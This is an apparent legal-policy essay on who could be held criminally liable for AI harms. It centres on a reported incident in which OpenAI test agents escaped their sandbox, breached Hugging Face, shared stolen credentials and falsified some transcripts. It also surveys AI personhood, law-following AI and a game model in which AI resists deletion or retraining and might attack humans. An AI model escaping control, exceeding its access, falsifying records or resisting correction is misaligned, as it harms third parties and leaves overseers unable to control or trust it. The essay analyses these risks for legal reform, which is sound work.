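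Even if the agents had been working in London, the new rule would probably not have made OpenAI guilty. It applies only if a senior manager commits the offence, which for computer misuse again requires intent to gain unauthorised access. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for responding to an earlier security incident had not understood the significance of the agents' communications.

Companies can therefore reduce their exposure to criminal law by replacing people with software. The law professor Mihailis Diamantis warned in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) that companies would become increasingly immune from liability as algorithms replaced employees. He was writing about lending and share trading, but the argument applies at least as well to AI agents that choose their own methods.

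### The responsibility gap, and how far negligence closes it

Philosophers and lawyers speak of a responsibility gap when something causes a harm for which nobody is responsible. Andreas Matthias coined the term in 2004 for machines whose behaviour their makers could not predict. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) applies it to AI agents that commit crimes, including agents that hire people online to carry out physical tasks. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to make money and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. The user did not intend a crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the people the agent hired may not have known what they were part of.

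Krook considers five such scenarios and four possible defendants in each: the user, the developer, the hired person and the agent. Of the 20 combinations, he finds the defendant clearly liable in one, possibly liable in ten, depending on what the defendant knew or intended, and not liable in nine. This count overstates the gap, because in five of the nine the defendant is the agent itself, which nobody can prosecute at present, and because a crime needs only one guilty party.

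The Hugging Face case is also simpler than most of Krook's scenarios because OpenAI built the models, wrote the instructions, ran the test and owned the computers it ran on. OpenAI was itself the user, so it cannot blame someone else for bypassing its safeguards. This makes the responsible company easy to identify, and the only difficulty is fitting its conduct to an offence.

Negligence seems a better fit, because it does not require anyone to have wanted the harm. Someone who owes others a duty of care is negligent if they fail to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. A well-known formula comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who said in 1947 that a person is careless if

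$$B < P \times L,$$

where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Krook treats *B* as the expected benefit of the whole activity, and worries that AI companies would point to future cures for cancer to excuse present harms. In Hand's version *B* is only the cost of the missing precaution. A company cannot justify leaving out a cheap monitor by arguing that AI in general is valuable.

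OpenAI already monitored its models' written reasoning on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The admission is damaging, although the company had improved the system after the incident using what it learned.

The harm was also fairly foreseeable, particularly by the end of June:

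- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining internet access that it was not supposed to have.
- On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using such a board. The on-call staff advised that it was not necessary to stop the test.
- On July 5, staff found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They took it offline and blocked the weaknesses they knew of.
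- On July 7, the cybersecurity tests resumed. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. A personal blog post, *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, adds that the paper introducing ExploitGym, which has an OpenAI co-author, had already described agents using flaws other than the ones assigned to them. There, GPT-5.5 solved 210 tasks, but 90 of its solutions did not count because they used other flaws. This is weaker evidence than the alerts in June, because finding a different flaw in the assigned program is very different from attacking another company.

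Hugging Face could probably have made a respectable case for negligence. Krook notes that professionals can defend themselves by showing that they followed an accepted practice, but only if the practice withstands logical scrutiny. Testing hacking agents without monitoring them would not necessarily be reasonable even if every laboratory did it.

Civil claims would leave most of the gap in criminal law open. Hacking offences generally require intent or knowledge, and English law punishes gross negligence as manslaughter only when someone has died. The American hacking statute lets victims sue only for violations of the statute, and it expressly excludes claims for negligently designed software. A victim who prefers to cooperate with the company can also choose not to pursue a claim. Slabe adds that damages move money between two parties without marking the conduct as wrong.

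### Treating the AI as an employee

Diamantis would keep the existing rules of corporate crime and extend them to software. According to *The Body Corporate* (Diamantis, 2021), the legal fiction that companies can break the law requires some account of the "bodies" through which they act. Employees are the obvious candidates. *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) adds any algorithm that a company substantially controls and substantially benefits from. The company would be liable for the algorithm's conduct as if a human employee were responsible.

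For the remaining element, the guilty mind, Diamantis (2019) proposes that courts attribute to a company the same mental state they would if its employees had behaved as the AI did. Nobody would have to decide whether software can intend anything, and he describes robot minds as science fiction that lawmakers should avoid.

Suppose 700 OpenAI employees had spent several days breaking into Hugging Face, sharing stolen credentials and telling each other that they weren't authorised to do this. A court could easily infer their intent. Under Diamantis's approach, it could infer the same intent for the company, and OpenAI might be guilty of intentional hacking.

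However, his two conditions raise problems. OpenAI controlled the agents in the sense that it trained them and ran them on its own computers, but they had escaped the restrictions it set. If a company no longer had "substantial control" once its agents escaped, the rule would not cover the cases that worry people most. Courts could avoid this by treating disobedient agents like disobedient employees. An American company can be held criminally responsible for an employee's crime even when it told the employee not to commit it.

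Benefit is harder to show, because OpenAI gained from testing its models but not from the break-in. An ordinary employee who hacked a third party only to cheat on an internal exam might well be acting outside the scope of the job. A prosecutor would have to argue that the benefit from the testing as a whole was enough.

Slabe objects that *respondeat superior* ignores the quality of a company's safeguards, so a careful company and a reckless one are equally guilty if their agents do the same thing. Safeguards don't change the verdict, but American prosecutors and judges do consider a company's compliance efforts when deciding on charges and sentences. People often make the same objection to holding companies liable for human employees, so Diamantis could reply that he is only asking the law to treat AI and employees alike.

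Slabe's objection about proof is more specific to AI. To infer a state of mind from a pattern of behaviour, a prosecutor must first establish the pattern, which can be complex and expensive. Wijk and colleagues had the company's cooperation, over a thousand unredacted transcripts and unusually generous access to AI models to analyse them. Even so, the transcripts weren't entirely reliable. The agents had researched how to falsify their records, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some falsified steps, all on a small scale.

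The proposal would do little in England. An AI agent that counts as an employee is still not a senior manager, so its conduct would not make the company guilty under section 250. English law would need both a new definition of employee and a different rule of attribution.

Krook prefers an Australian idea called systems intentionality, which the legal scholar Elise Bant developed and judges of Australia's High Court endorsed in 2024. It locates a company's state of mind in its systems, policies and practices. Krook suggests that a company with a poor safety culture and no proper testing could count as reckless. A court would then examine OpenAI's gaps in monitoring and its unclear rules for escalating warnings, not what the agents "intended". This restores the safeguards that Slabe finds missing from Diamantis's approach. But recklessness requires knowledge of the risk, and a badly designed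 system can be dangerous without anyone knowing it. If courts counted every weak safety system as reckless, they would be treating negligence as the more serious fault of recklessness.

### A crime of failing to prevent harm

Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser in Australia, proposes a new offence based on a recent British one. Under section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, a large organisation is guilty if an employee, agent or other associated person commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation or its clients. It has a defence if it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none. An organisation is large if it meets at least two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million and more than 250 employees. The penalty is a fine. The offence took effect on September 1,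 2025, as Dechert's *The UK’s New Failure to Prevent Fraud Offence* (2025) notes.

Section 199 would not cover the Hugging Face intrusion, which was not obviously a fraud and which no associated *person* committed. Slabe's version removes both requirements. A prosecutor would have to prove two things:

1. Conduct by an AI system caused harm above a threshold set in the statute. It would not matter what the system knew or intended.
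2. The defendant developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include using it inside the company.

The company could then avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the harm. Slabe describes the result as a negligence offence with the burden of persuasion reversed.

The definition of deployment matters for the July intrusion because OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage. If the definition includes internal use, the second element is easy to prove. The first depends on where Parliament or Congress sets the threshold for harm. Stolen credentials, copied code and weeks of repair work might meet a financial threshold, but not one that requires deaths or damage to critical infrastructure.

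Most of the trial would be about precautions. OpenAI could point out that it had tested its isolated environment and that the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws in another company's software. It could add that it must switch off some safeguards to find out what a model can do, and that it repaired the weaknesses it found on July 5. The prosecutor would cite the missing monitors, the decision of June 27 and how quickly testing resumed. The defence looks weak on the published facts. OpenAI itself says, with the benefit of hindsight, that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

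The offence may be too broad. It covers AI conduct even if the same conduct would not be criminal in a person, so a fatal error by a medical system could satisfy both elements. So could a user's crime, if it counted as harm caused by the system. The threshold and the defence would have to exclude all the cases that do not deserve prosecution. The offence may also be too narrow. A business that turned somebody else's model into a dangerous agent would escape liability because it had deployed the system without developing it.

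Nobody has settled what counts as a reasonable precaution for autonomous AI. For fraud, the Home Office has published guidance, as the 2023 Act requires. But companies have decades of experience with false invoices and very little with hundreds of cooperating agents. A vague standard could also reward companies for paperwork. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record the risks, containment measures and approvals for every test with reduced safeguards, because these records can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. This advice would make some companies think harder about the risks, but others might improve only their records.

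#### The reversed burden of proof

Criminal defendants do not normally have to prove their innocence. Under Slabe's offence, however, a company whose AI had caused serious harm would be convicted if the court could not tell whether its precautions were reasonable. The company would therefore have to prove that it took reasonable precautions, even though failing to take them is the only blameworthy part of the offence.

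Slabe answers that the burden of proof should fall on the company because it holds the evidence. OpenAI knows which monitors it was running, who saw the alerts and why testing resumed, while an outsider may struggle to find out. A company also cannot go to prison, although a conviction could still do it serious harm.

US and UK courts accept some reversed burdens of proof. The US Supreme Court allows legislatures to make defendants prove a defence, provided that the prosecution still proves every element of the crime. In 2004 the House of Lords upheld a rule that people found drunk in charge of a parked car must prove they were unlikely to drive it. In the same judgment it refused to place a similar burden on people accused of belonging to a terrorist organisation, who faced up to ten years in prison. An offence that leads only to a corporate fine, and depends on facts the company knows best,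 looks closer to the drink-driving offence than to the terrorism offence.

One compromise would be to require the company to produce some evidence of its precautions, after which the prosecution would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that they were inadequate. This would protect innocent companies better, but it would make convictions even rarer than Slabe already expects. He thinks the offence would work mainly by changing how companies behave, so its success would be hard to measure.

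### Strict liability for systemic risks

Krook would go further and make developers criminally liable, regardless of fault, when their agents create systemic risks. By this he means large-scale dangers to whole societies, economies or infrastructures, which can be cumulative and irreversible. He compares agents that escape their developers' control to chemicals that leak into rivers. In some pollution cases, prosecutors only have to prove that the company caused the leak.

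Krook limits the offence to systemic risks, so an escape alone isn't enough. If it were, OpenAI would be guilty without any debate about monitors or alerts. The damage at Hugging Face was serious for one company and contained within days. A prosecutor might still argue that several hundred agents attacking an important AI platform endangered everyone who relied on it. The defence could reply that a danger to one platform's customers isn't a danger to society. A criminal statute would have to define "systemic" much more precisely for companies to know in advance what it prohibits.

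Slabe accepts strict liability for missed reporting deadlines and sympathises with it in civil law, but rejects it for serious crimes. He notes that the US Supreme Court has largely confined criminal liability without fault to regulatory offences with modest penalties. In *United States v. Park* (1975), for example, the court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a company warehouse. He was fined only $250, and even so, he would have had a defence if he had been powerless to prevent the violation. A catastrophe caused by AI would call for a far heavier penalty, and Slabe argues that convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express.

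Krook also acknowledges that users can still trick models into ignoring their safeguards, despite more than twenty years of research on adversarial attacks. If no available precaution is fully effective, strict liability punishes a developer partly for bad luck, and the only certain way to avoid conviction is not to build the system. A legislature that wants that effect because it considers frontier AI too dangerous to build could ban it openly instead of waiting to prosecute a company whose safeguards fail.

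### Punishment after the event

As proposed, all these offences require an AI system to have already done something harmful. The threat of punishment can still prevent harm, because a company that fears conviction has a reason to install monitors and act on alerts. That works for an intrusion like the one in July, because the company, its victim and the courts still exist afterwards. After human extinction, nobody would be left to prosecute, and the threat of a fine is unlikely to deter a manager who is not deterred by the prospect of dying along with everyone else.

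Criminal liability for companies could still reduce the risk indirectly. OpenAI called the intrusion a "warning shot" and now requires monitoring for all tests in which its more capable models use tools. A prosecution could force less willing companies to make similar changes after a minor incident, before their systems could cause a major one. This would work only if minor incidents come first, someone notices them, and they resemble a potential catastrophe closely enough for the same safeguards to help prevent it.

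It also depends on a court deciding such a case before far more capable systems arrive. Criminal cases against large companies often take years, and a new offence could not apply retroactively to the July intrusion.

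## Laws addressed to the AI itself

No court can try the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that AI systems are objects in law, like cars and dogs, wherever legislators or judges have ruled on the matter. If prosecutors could charge the agents, they would be easy to convict, because they meant to get in and some recognised that it was wrong.

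Some scholars want to apply the law to the AI itself anyway, by punishing AI systems, designing them to obey legal duties, or giving them rights that they would not want to lose. The key question for the risk of superintelligence is whether such laws would still work on a system more capable than the people enforcing them.

### Hallevy's robot defendants

In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, Hallevy (2010), an Israeli legal scholar, proposed three models for crimes that involve AI.

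1. The AI is an innocent instrument. Somebody uses it to commit a crime, much as an adult might send a small child to steal, and the law treats what it did as that person's act.
2. The harm is a foreseeable consequence. A programmer designs a system to commit one crime, and it commits a different or worse one. The programmer answers for that crime too.
3. The AI is directly liable. It decides to commit the offence on the basis of its own experience or calculations, and a court convicts it.

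Nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted a break-in or planned any other crime, so only direct liability would fit the July intrusion.

In *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Giannini explains how Hallevy applies the usual elements of a crime to machines. Hallevy drops the traditional requirement that a guilty act be willed, so even a very simple machine can commit one. For awareness, the system must take in data and combine them into a general picture, as a robot guard does when it detects a figure, asks who is there and checks the answer against its records. For intent, Hallevy borrows the courts' presumption that a person who foresees that a result is very likely, and goes ahead, intended it. A computer that estimates the odds of an outcome and acts on the estimate would meet this test.

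Applying the presumption to software assumes that software can want or accept an outcome, which is the point in dispute. Courts need the presumption because they cannot look into a defendant's mind, and it is reasonable because people who know what will happen usually accept that outcome.

The legal scholar Ying Hu instead complains that Hallevy barely explains why anyone should punish a robot. He seems to assume that the practice of punishing companies settles the matter. He may partly want to reassure people, since in *I, Robot- I, Criminal* he traces most of the public's fear of AI robots to the belief that the law does not apply to them.

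Giannini sorts this literature into expansionists, moderates and sceptics. Expansionists, including Hallevy and Hu, would punish AI directly or radically change the elements of crime. Hu proposes a criminal code for robots that make moral decisions, can communicate them and act without immediate supervision. Her penalties include rewriting the robot's moral algorithms and taking fines from an insurance fund. Diamantis, a moderate, would treat software like an employee and keep the company as the defendant. Peter Asaro, a sceptic, argues that punishing robots would not achieve retribution, reform or deterrence. Hu criticises three other sceptics, Sabine Gless, Emily Silverman and Thomas Weigend, for considering only robots that already exist. Her criticism is fair, since an argument based on the limits of today's machines may not hold for a superintelligence.

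### What punishment could achieve

Giannini also counts Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, as moderates. They consider cases in which an AI system causes harm and prosecutors cannot identify any human criminal behind it. They see a coherent case for punishing the AI, because the law already convicts companies, which have no minds of their own, and sometimes convicts people without proof of fault. Punishment might also deter others and express society's condemnation. Even so, they reject punishing AI because it might have serious drawbacks and would certainly require radical changes to the law. They prefer modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, perhaps with wider civil liability.

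Their conclusion covers AI of every kind. With a superintelligence, each purpose of punishment has its own difficulty.

Retribution gives offenders what they deserve, so it requires an offender who can deserve something. Even Hallevy thinks it useless for machines. Christina Mulligan defends it for the victims' sake, and suggests that a robot's victim might be justified in taking a baseball bat to it in an empty field. Many people seem to share the impulse. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, by Lima, Cha and colleagues, reports two studies with 3,559 participants, who wanted to punish automated agents even though they did not think the agents had mental states. The participants did not expect the punishment to achieve retribution or deterrence. They were also unwilling to let the agents own assets, so a court would have nothing to confiscate.

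*Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) warns that the law may lose legitimacy if it entirely ignores people's desire to punish AI. This is a reason to take victims seriously after an ordinary accident, but it has little bearing on a catastrophe, because nobody could punish an uncontrolled superintelligence and there might be no surviving victims.

Deterrence does not require blame, only a defendant that changes its behaviour to avoid a penalty. Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *'Hard AI crime'*, would therefore stop trying to blame AI systems and concentrate on deterring them. Their example is a trading agent that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts. If the agent weighs costs against gains, a penalty is one more cost. In the simplest economic model of crime, a penalty deters only if

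$$p \times S > G,$$

where *p* is the chance of punishment, *S* the size of the penalty and *G* the gain from the crime. Suppose the agent can make $1 million by manipulating the market and has a one in ten chance of punishment. The penalty must then exceed $10 million. If a more capable agent can reduce the chance to one in a thousand, the penalty must exceed $1 billion. The loss must also matter to whatever the agent is trying to achieve, which depends on how its developers trained it.

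The threat of punishment cannot deter a system that has nothing to lose. Salib and Goldstein (2024) point out in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* that an AI with goals humans do not share already expects them to turn it off, so punishment gives it no further reason to behave. Punishing the AI might still influence its owner. Hu expects manufacturers and users to install safeguards to avoid sanctions on their robots, but a fine on the company would have the same effect more directly.

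Incapacitation, which removes the offender's ability to do more harm, suits machines best. Engineers can erase a model, retrain it or cut off its internet access. Hallevy would reserve incapacitation for systems that prove unable to learn better behaviour. However, it does not require a criminal trial, just as a regulator can recall a faulty car without one. Erasing one copy of a model also achieves little if other copies are running. The main weakness is that nobody can carry out a court's shutdown order once humans have lost control of the system.

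### Agents built to obey the law

A legal duty can also work without the threat of punishment if engineers have built the AI to comply with it. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three colleagues argue for AI agents that refuse to break the law for the people they serve, above all in high-stakes settings such as government. A ruler who wants to break the law today needs soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. AI agents loyal only to their users would carry out illegal orders, which could remove that obstacle.

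In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein distinguish their approach from that of O'Keefe and colleagues, who want to train AI systems to be internally motivated to follow the law. Salib and Goldstein would instead give the systems external incentives, such as the risk of losing a lawsuit. Internal motivation is attractive for superintelligence because it does not depend on overseers being stronger than the AI or able to detect its violations.

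Noam Kolt, Nicholas Caputo and colleagues set out a broader research programme in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026). They would design AI systems to comply with laws, but also use methods of legal interpretation to guide how those systems reason, and use legal concepts as models for solving problems of trust and cooperation. The law of agency, for example, has long dealt with representatives who know more than the people they act for.

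#### How an object can have duties

An AI system without legal personhood seems unable to have legal duties. A legislature could avoid this problem by requiring developers to build agents that refuse any act that would be a crime if a human did it. The agents would then behave as though they had legal duties of their own.

A legislature could also give AI systems duties without giving them rights. The law has separated the two before. Newborn babies have rights but no duties. American slave states treated enslaved people as property and still tried them for crimes. Roman slaves had no legal personality either, but as *From Slaves to Synths* describes, they could do business with a fund called a *peculium*. Chesterman understandably thinks the law of slavery is a poor foundation for new rules, but it shows that the law can hold someone to a duty while denying them rights.

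*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) distinguishes legal personhood from legal agency, the capacity to create rights and duties through one's own actions. A newborn has personhood but not agency, while an AI agent that orders goods and accepts a seller's terms arguably has something like agency without being a legal person. Lawyers can use Fourie's framework to consider this possibility without deciding whether the AI is a moral agent.

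#### Rules written for humans

Existing laws may fit AI agents badly because many depend on the actor's state of mind. For example, taking a stranger's suitcase and meaning to keep it is normally theft, but not if the taker thinks it is hers. A law-following agent would have to know which of its internal processes count as intending or believing something before it could tell whether it was about to commit a crime.

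Other laws assume human limits. Anyone may write to a public office to complain, but an agent that sent 100,000 different complaints a day could bring the office to a halt, possibly without breaking any rule. Legislators have also had no reason to forbid things that no human could do, so a superintelligence might cause great harm lawfully.

Strict obedience can be harmful too. Police overlook many minor offences, and some governments pass laws that a decent official should refuse to carry out. O'Keefe and colleagues address part of this problem by focusing on central rules, such as core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Turning broad principles into instructions for machines is harder. Chesterman describes proposals to translate due process into explainability and equality into reducing bias. Such translations leave out much of the original principle. For example, a defendant who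 receives a perfect explanation of the verdict has not had due process if nobody heard her side.

Knowing a rule does not guarantee following it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Mythos 5 concluded that its target was simulated, so a law against harming real people would also have seemed irrelevant. Getting AI to obey the law is therefore a goal for alignment research, and researchers still need a reliable way to do it. If they fail, a superintelligence might obey only while obedience suited its other aims. Success would mean that it obeyed even when nobody could force it to, which no system of punishment can achieve. Humans would still have to keep control of lawmaking, because even a law-abiding agent could write the lenient rules that Kolt worries about.

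### Why each side attacks first

Salib and Goldstein assume that alignment has at least partly failed and a capable AI has goals of its own. Under present law, the AI belongs to the company that made it. If its goals overlap 40% with the company's and a replacement's would overlap 80%, the company has a good reason to delete or retrain it, and courts and police would support the company. The AI has a good reason to resist, as Bostrom argued a system with almost any goal would.

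They model this as a game between two players, "AIs" and "humans". Attacking means trying to disable the other side permanently. For humans, that includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If the humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by ignoring them. If the humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. The AI does better by attacking in either case, and the same numbers apply to the humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though each could have had 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

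The figures are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Salib and Goldstein assume that the winner takes whatever survives, that attacking is safer than waiting to defend, and that a war between two attackers destroys the most. They acknowledge that other games might describe the situation, but chose the prisoner's dilemma because it is the best known and the hardest to escape. Lawmakers can therefore use the model to see what would follow if humans and AI were in such a dilemma, but it is not evidence that they will be.

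In Salib and Goldstein's model, giving the AI a right not to be deleted would keep the peace only while its owners made it work for them. An AI that obeyed would get a payoff of 1,500 and the humans 3,500. The AI would obey because a war would give it only 1,000. If humans became kinder and let the AI pursue its own goals, it could get 5,000 by attacking them, and the peace would end.

It also depends heavily on the figures. The AI will fight unless it gets more than 1,000. The humans must keep more than 3,000, or they will do better by leaving the AI alone, so the two sides together need more than 4,000. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would satisfy both. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, since everything it gained from such a right would be a loss to the humans who could repeal that right.

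### How trade is meant to change the game

Trade can make both sides better off. Humans might, for example, give an AI some computing time to use as it likes in return for a new vaccine. At present the AI could not enforce such a bargain, and its owner could take whatever it earned. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrongfully harm them.

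They do not expect the two sides to sign a contract promising not to attack. If either side broke it, no court would survive to enforce it. Courts could enforce small bargains, however, and the parties could repeat them. In the model, each bargain gives 3 to each side, so after 1,667 of them each has 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking. The game then looks like this:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
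|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0 / 5,000 | More than 5,000 / more than 5,000 |

Each side does best to trade if the other trades and to attack if the other attacks, so the game has a peaceful equilibrium and a violent one. Salib and Goldstein hope that legal rights would lead both sides to expect peace, partly by signalling that humans intend to cooperate.

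That requires a lot of trust. Let *q* be the probability that the other side attacks and *X* the total gain from peaceful trade. Trading is better than attacking only if

$$X(1-q) > 1{,}000q + 5{,}000(1-q).$$

When *X* is 5,001, a player should trade only if it estimates the chance of attack at less than about 0.1%. When *X* reaches 6,000, after 2,000 bargains, that limit rises to 50%. Trade is therefore a fragile basis for peace unless both sides expect trade to be worth much more than victory.

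In the model, a bargain in the distant future is also worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just require more bargains, but this is true only if the discount is very small. Suppose trade has a probability *d* of ending for good after each bargain. The expected total is then 3/*d*, which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is less than 0.06%. Bigger gains from each bargain would raise this limit, but an AI that expected to need humans less every year would have good reason to discount the future heavily.

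There is some evidence that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing less conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other. They also cite a randomised trial in which Israelis became more likely to vote for peace after getting the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks. These findings concern relations between groups of humans, so they are weak evidence about an AI that could become far more capable than its trading partners.

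The July incidents raise a further doubt, because the agents seem to have been trying only to complete their assigned tasks. Property is valuable to an agent with lasting goals of its own, but an agent that cares only about finishing its current task has little use for savings and no reason to spare humans so that it can trade with them next year.

### What humans could sell to a superintelligence

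Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on humans having something worth buying. For a while, humans may be better at some tasks, such as delicate manual work. They expect this advantage to run out eventually. After that, their argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that a less efficient worker can still be worth hiring if a better one has more valuable things to do.

Their example is a tax lawyer, Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would need an hour and charge $300. Alice would give up $500 of legal work by doing the return herself, so she hires Betty, although Betty is slower.

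A superintelligence might hire humans for the same reason. An AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers, for example, could maintain its own computers better than any human, but controlling the repair robots would take computing power away from the search. It might therefore pay humans to do the repairs and keep its chips for mathematics. This argument works if the AI is short of advanced chips, which humans can live without. If it is short of energy, which humans also need, it would do better to take over the world's power supply and, as Salib and Goldstein put it, let humans "starve in the dark".

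Comparative advantage guarantees that some trade could benefit both sides, which explains why a superintelligence might hire people. But even if chips were the only thing it lacked, it might not pay them enough to live on. It would also compare the value of their labour with that of the land and materials they use, and comparative advantage doesn't explain why it would respect their property.

War destroys resources, which gives both sides some reason to settle. Salib and Goldstein imagine two sides with equal chances of winning a war that would destroy 20% of all resources. Each expects to end up with 40%, so each should prefer any peaceful settlement that gives it more. If the AI instead had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1% of resources, it would expect to end up with about 98% and would reject any settlement that left humans with more than about 2%.

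Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal has limits. They expect rights to make a difference only for AI systems between low-power ones, which humans can reliably control, and high-power ones, which could reliably overpower humanity. Against a high-power system, they think humanity would die whether or not the system had rights. Some superintelligent systems might fall in the middle group if they still needed something from humans.

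They also recognise that an AI could use its earnings to become high-power. They would therefore forbid AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight and from investing in weapons or political influence, and might require them to record how they use computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI escape control, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. They would not give AI systems a right to privacy or a right to copy themselves. They also suggest an off-switch, though an imperfect one, and a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency.

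These rules can deter an AI that owns property, because it has something to lose, but they stop working when it would gain more by seizing everyone else's property than by keeping its own. Lawmakers would also have to grant the rights before the first system reached the middle group, and Salib and Goldstein concede that it will probably be hard to know when that is about to happen.

### Personhood, and whether human law would stay in charge

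The rights to own property and make contracts would make an AI a legal person for at least some purposes. Salib and Goldstein see a precedent in companies, which have these rights although they are not human. Chesterman thinks the comparison fails because companies are made up of people, and their decisions can ultimately be traced to human agents and shareholders. An AI system's behaviour can be opaque even to its makers.

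Chesterman distinguishes two reasons for making something a legal person, one of which is instrumental, meaning that doing so is useful. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Chesterman objects that if a driverless car were its own legal person, the manufacturer could leave crash victims to sue a car that owned nothing. This objection is weaker against Salib and Goldstein, whose AI systems would own property, but a developer could still ensure that the dangerous systems owned very little.

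The inherent reason for granting legal personhood is that something deserves it for its own sake. Chesterman sees no evidence that any AI system is conscious, and compares judging AI by its conversation to granting legal standing to an eloquent parrot. American courts have refused personhood even to chimpanzees, reasoning that rights come with duties. Critics replied that infants have rights without duties. An AI system might be able to carry out legal duties much better than a chimpanzee without feeling anything.

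Chesterman concludes that most legal systems could make AI a legal person, but that none has to and none should at present. He would reconsider if a system showed sustained consciousness, empathy and accountability. Alexander and colleagues are more worried about waiting too long. They argue that treating every future AI system as an object could make the law inconsistent, for example if people wanted to marry their companion robots or leave them an inheritance. They also point out that giving an AI system the status of a company differs greatly from recognising it as an individual, whose basic rights do not depend on legislation.

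Superintelligence leads Chesterman to a more basic question, which is whether human law would remain sovereign at all. Licences, liability and sanctions work because the state can compel obedience. A superintelligence might predict and block every attempt to restrain it, or manipulate the officials in charge. Making it a legal person would not give the state any more power over it. He suggests four possible responses:

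- States could reserve legal personality for humans and their institutions.
- They could make it a crime to create self-aware or self-replicating machines.
- They could let AI systems act on behalf of humans in limited fields, with humans liable for the results.
- An international charter could coordinate how countries treat AI systems as standards change.

Neither reserving personality for humans nor adopting an international charter on its legal status would restrain a superintelligence that ignored the courts. Limits on what AI systems may do would help only while humans could enforce them. The ban on creating such machines is different because it applies to people, whom the state can still arrest. But Chesterman doubts that it would work well. Prohibition might drive the research underground or abroad, and legislators would struggle to define in computational terms how closely a machine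 may resemble a human mind.

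## Making dangerous AI research a crime before any harm

Criminal law can bind the people who build AI systems, even if not the systems themselves. Magata proposes allowing research on human-level AI to continue but making it a crime to do that research without certain safeguards. A researcher could be guilty even if her system had caused no harm and might never have caused any.

### Why the existing crimes come too late

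A laboratory director might train a system close to human-level ability and, to save time, leave out the mechanism for shutting it down. Most existing offences are result crimes, which require harm to have occurred, so a prosecutor would have to wait until people died. Magata calls punishment at that point completely pointless because his aim is to prevent those deaths.

The law of attempts applies earlier but, as he describes it, only once a specific risk to a protected interest has arisen. By the time anyone could prove such a risk, the system might already be out of control. The director was also not trying to hurt anyone.

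Preparation offences apply at the earliest stage. Japan punishes a person who buys poison in order to kill, even if she never goes near the victim. But she must intend to kill, and the director intends only to build a useful product. German and Japanese lawyers also recognise a weaker form of intent, *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees that harm is possible and accepts it, but Magata thinks AI researchers lack this intent too.

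He is probably right about most of them, though this was clearer in 2021. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They could hardly claim now that they never foresaw that risk. Still, a person who foresees a disaster but carries on because she trusts her precautions has not accepted the disaster, and is at most careless.

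### Could reckless endangerment already apply?

Magata mentions endangerment offences only as a subject for later discussion, but they fit the director's case better than any of the crimes he rejects. *Criminalizing Endangerment*, by the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, distinguishes them from attacks. An attacker intends harm and fails if nobody is hurt, while a person who endangers others takes a risk of harm she does not want and may be relieved when nothing happens. Her typical fault is recklessness, which shows that she does not care about other people's interests as she should.

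English law has no general offence of endangering people, only specific ones such as dangerous driving. The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on, has a general offence. A person is guilty if she recklessly does something that "places or may place" another person in danger of death or serious injury. The words "may place" mean the prosecutor does not have to identify anyone who was actually in danger. On its face, the offence covers a laboratory that recklessly risks everyone's life.

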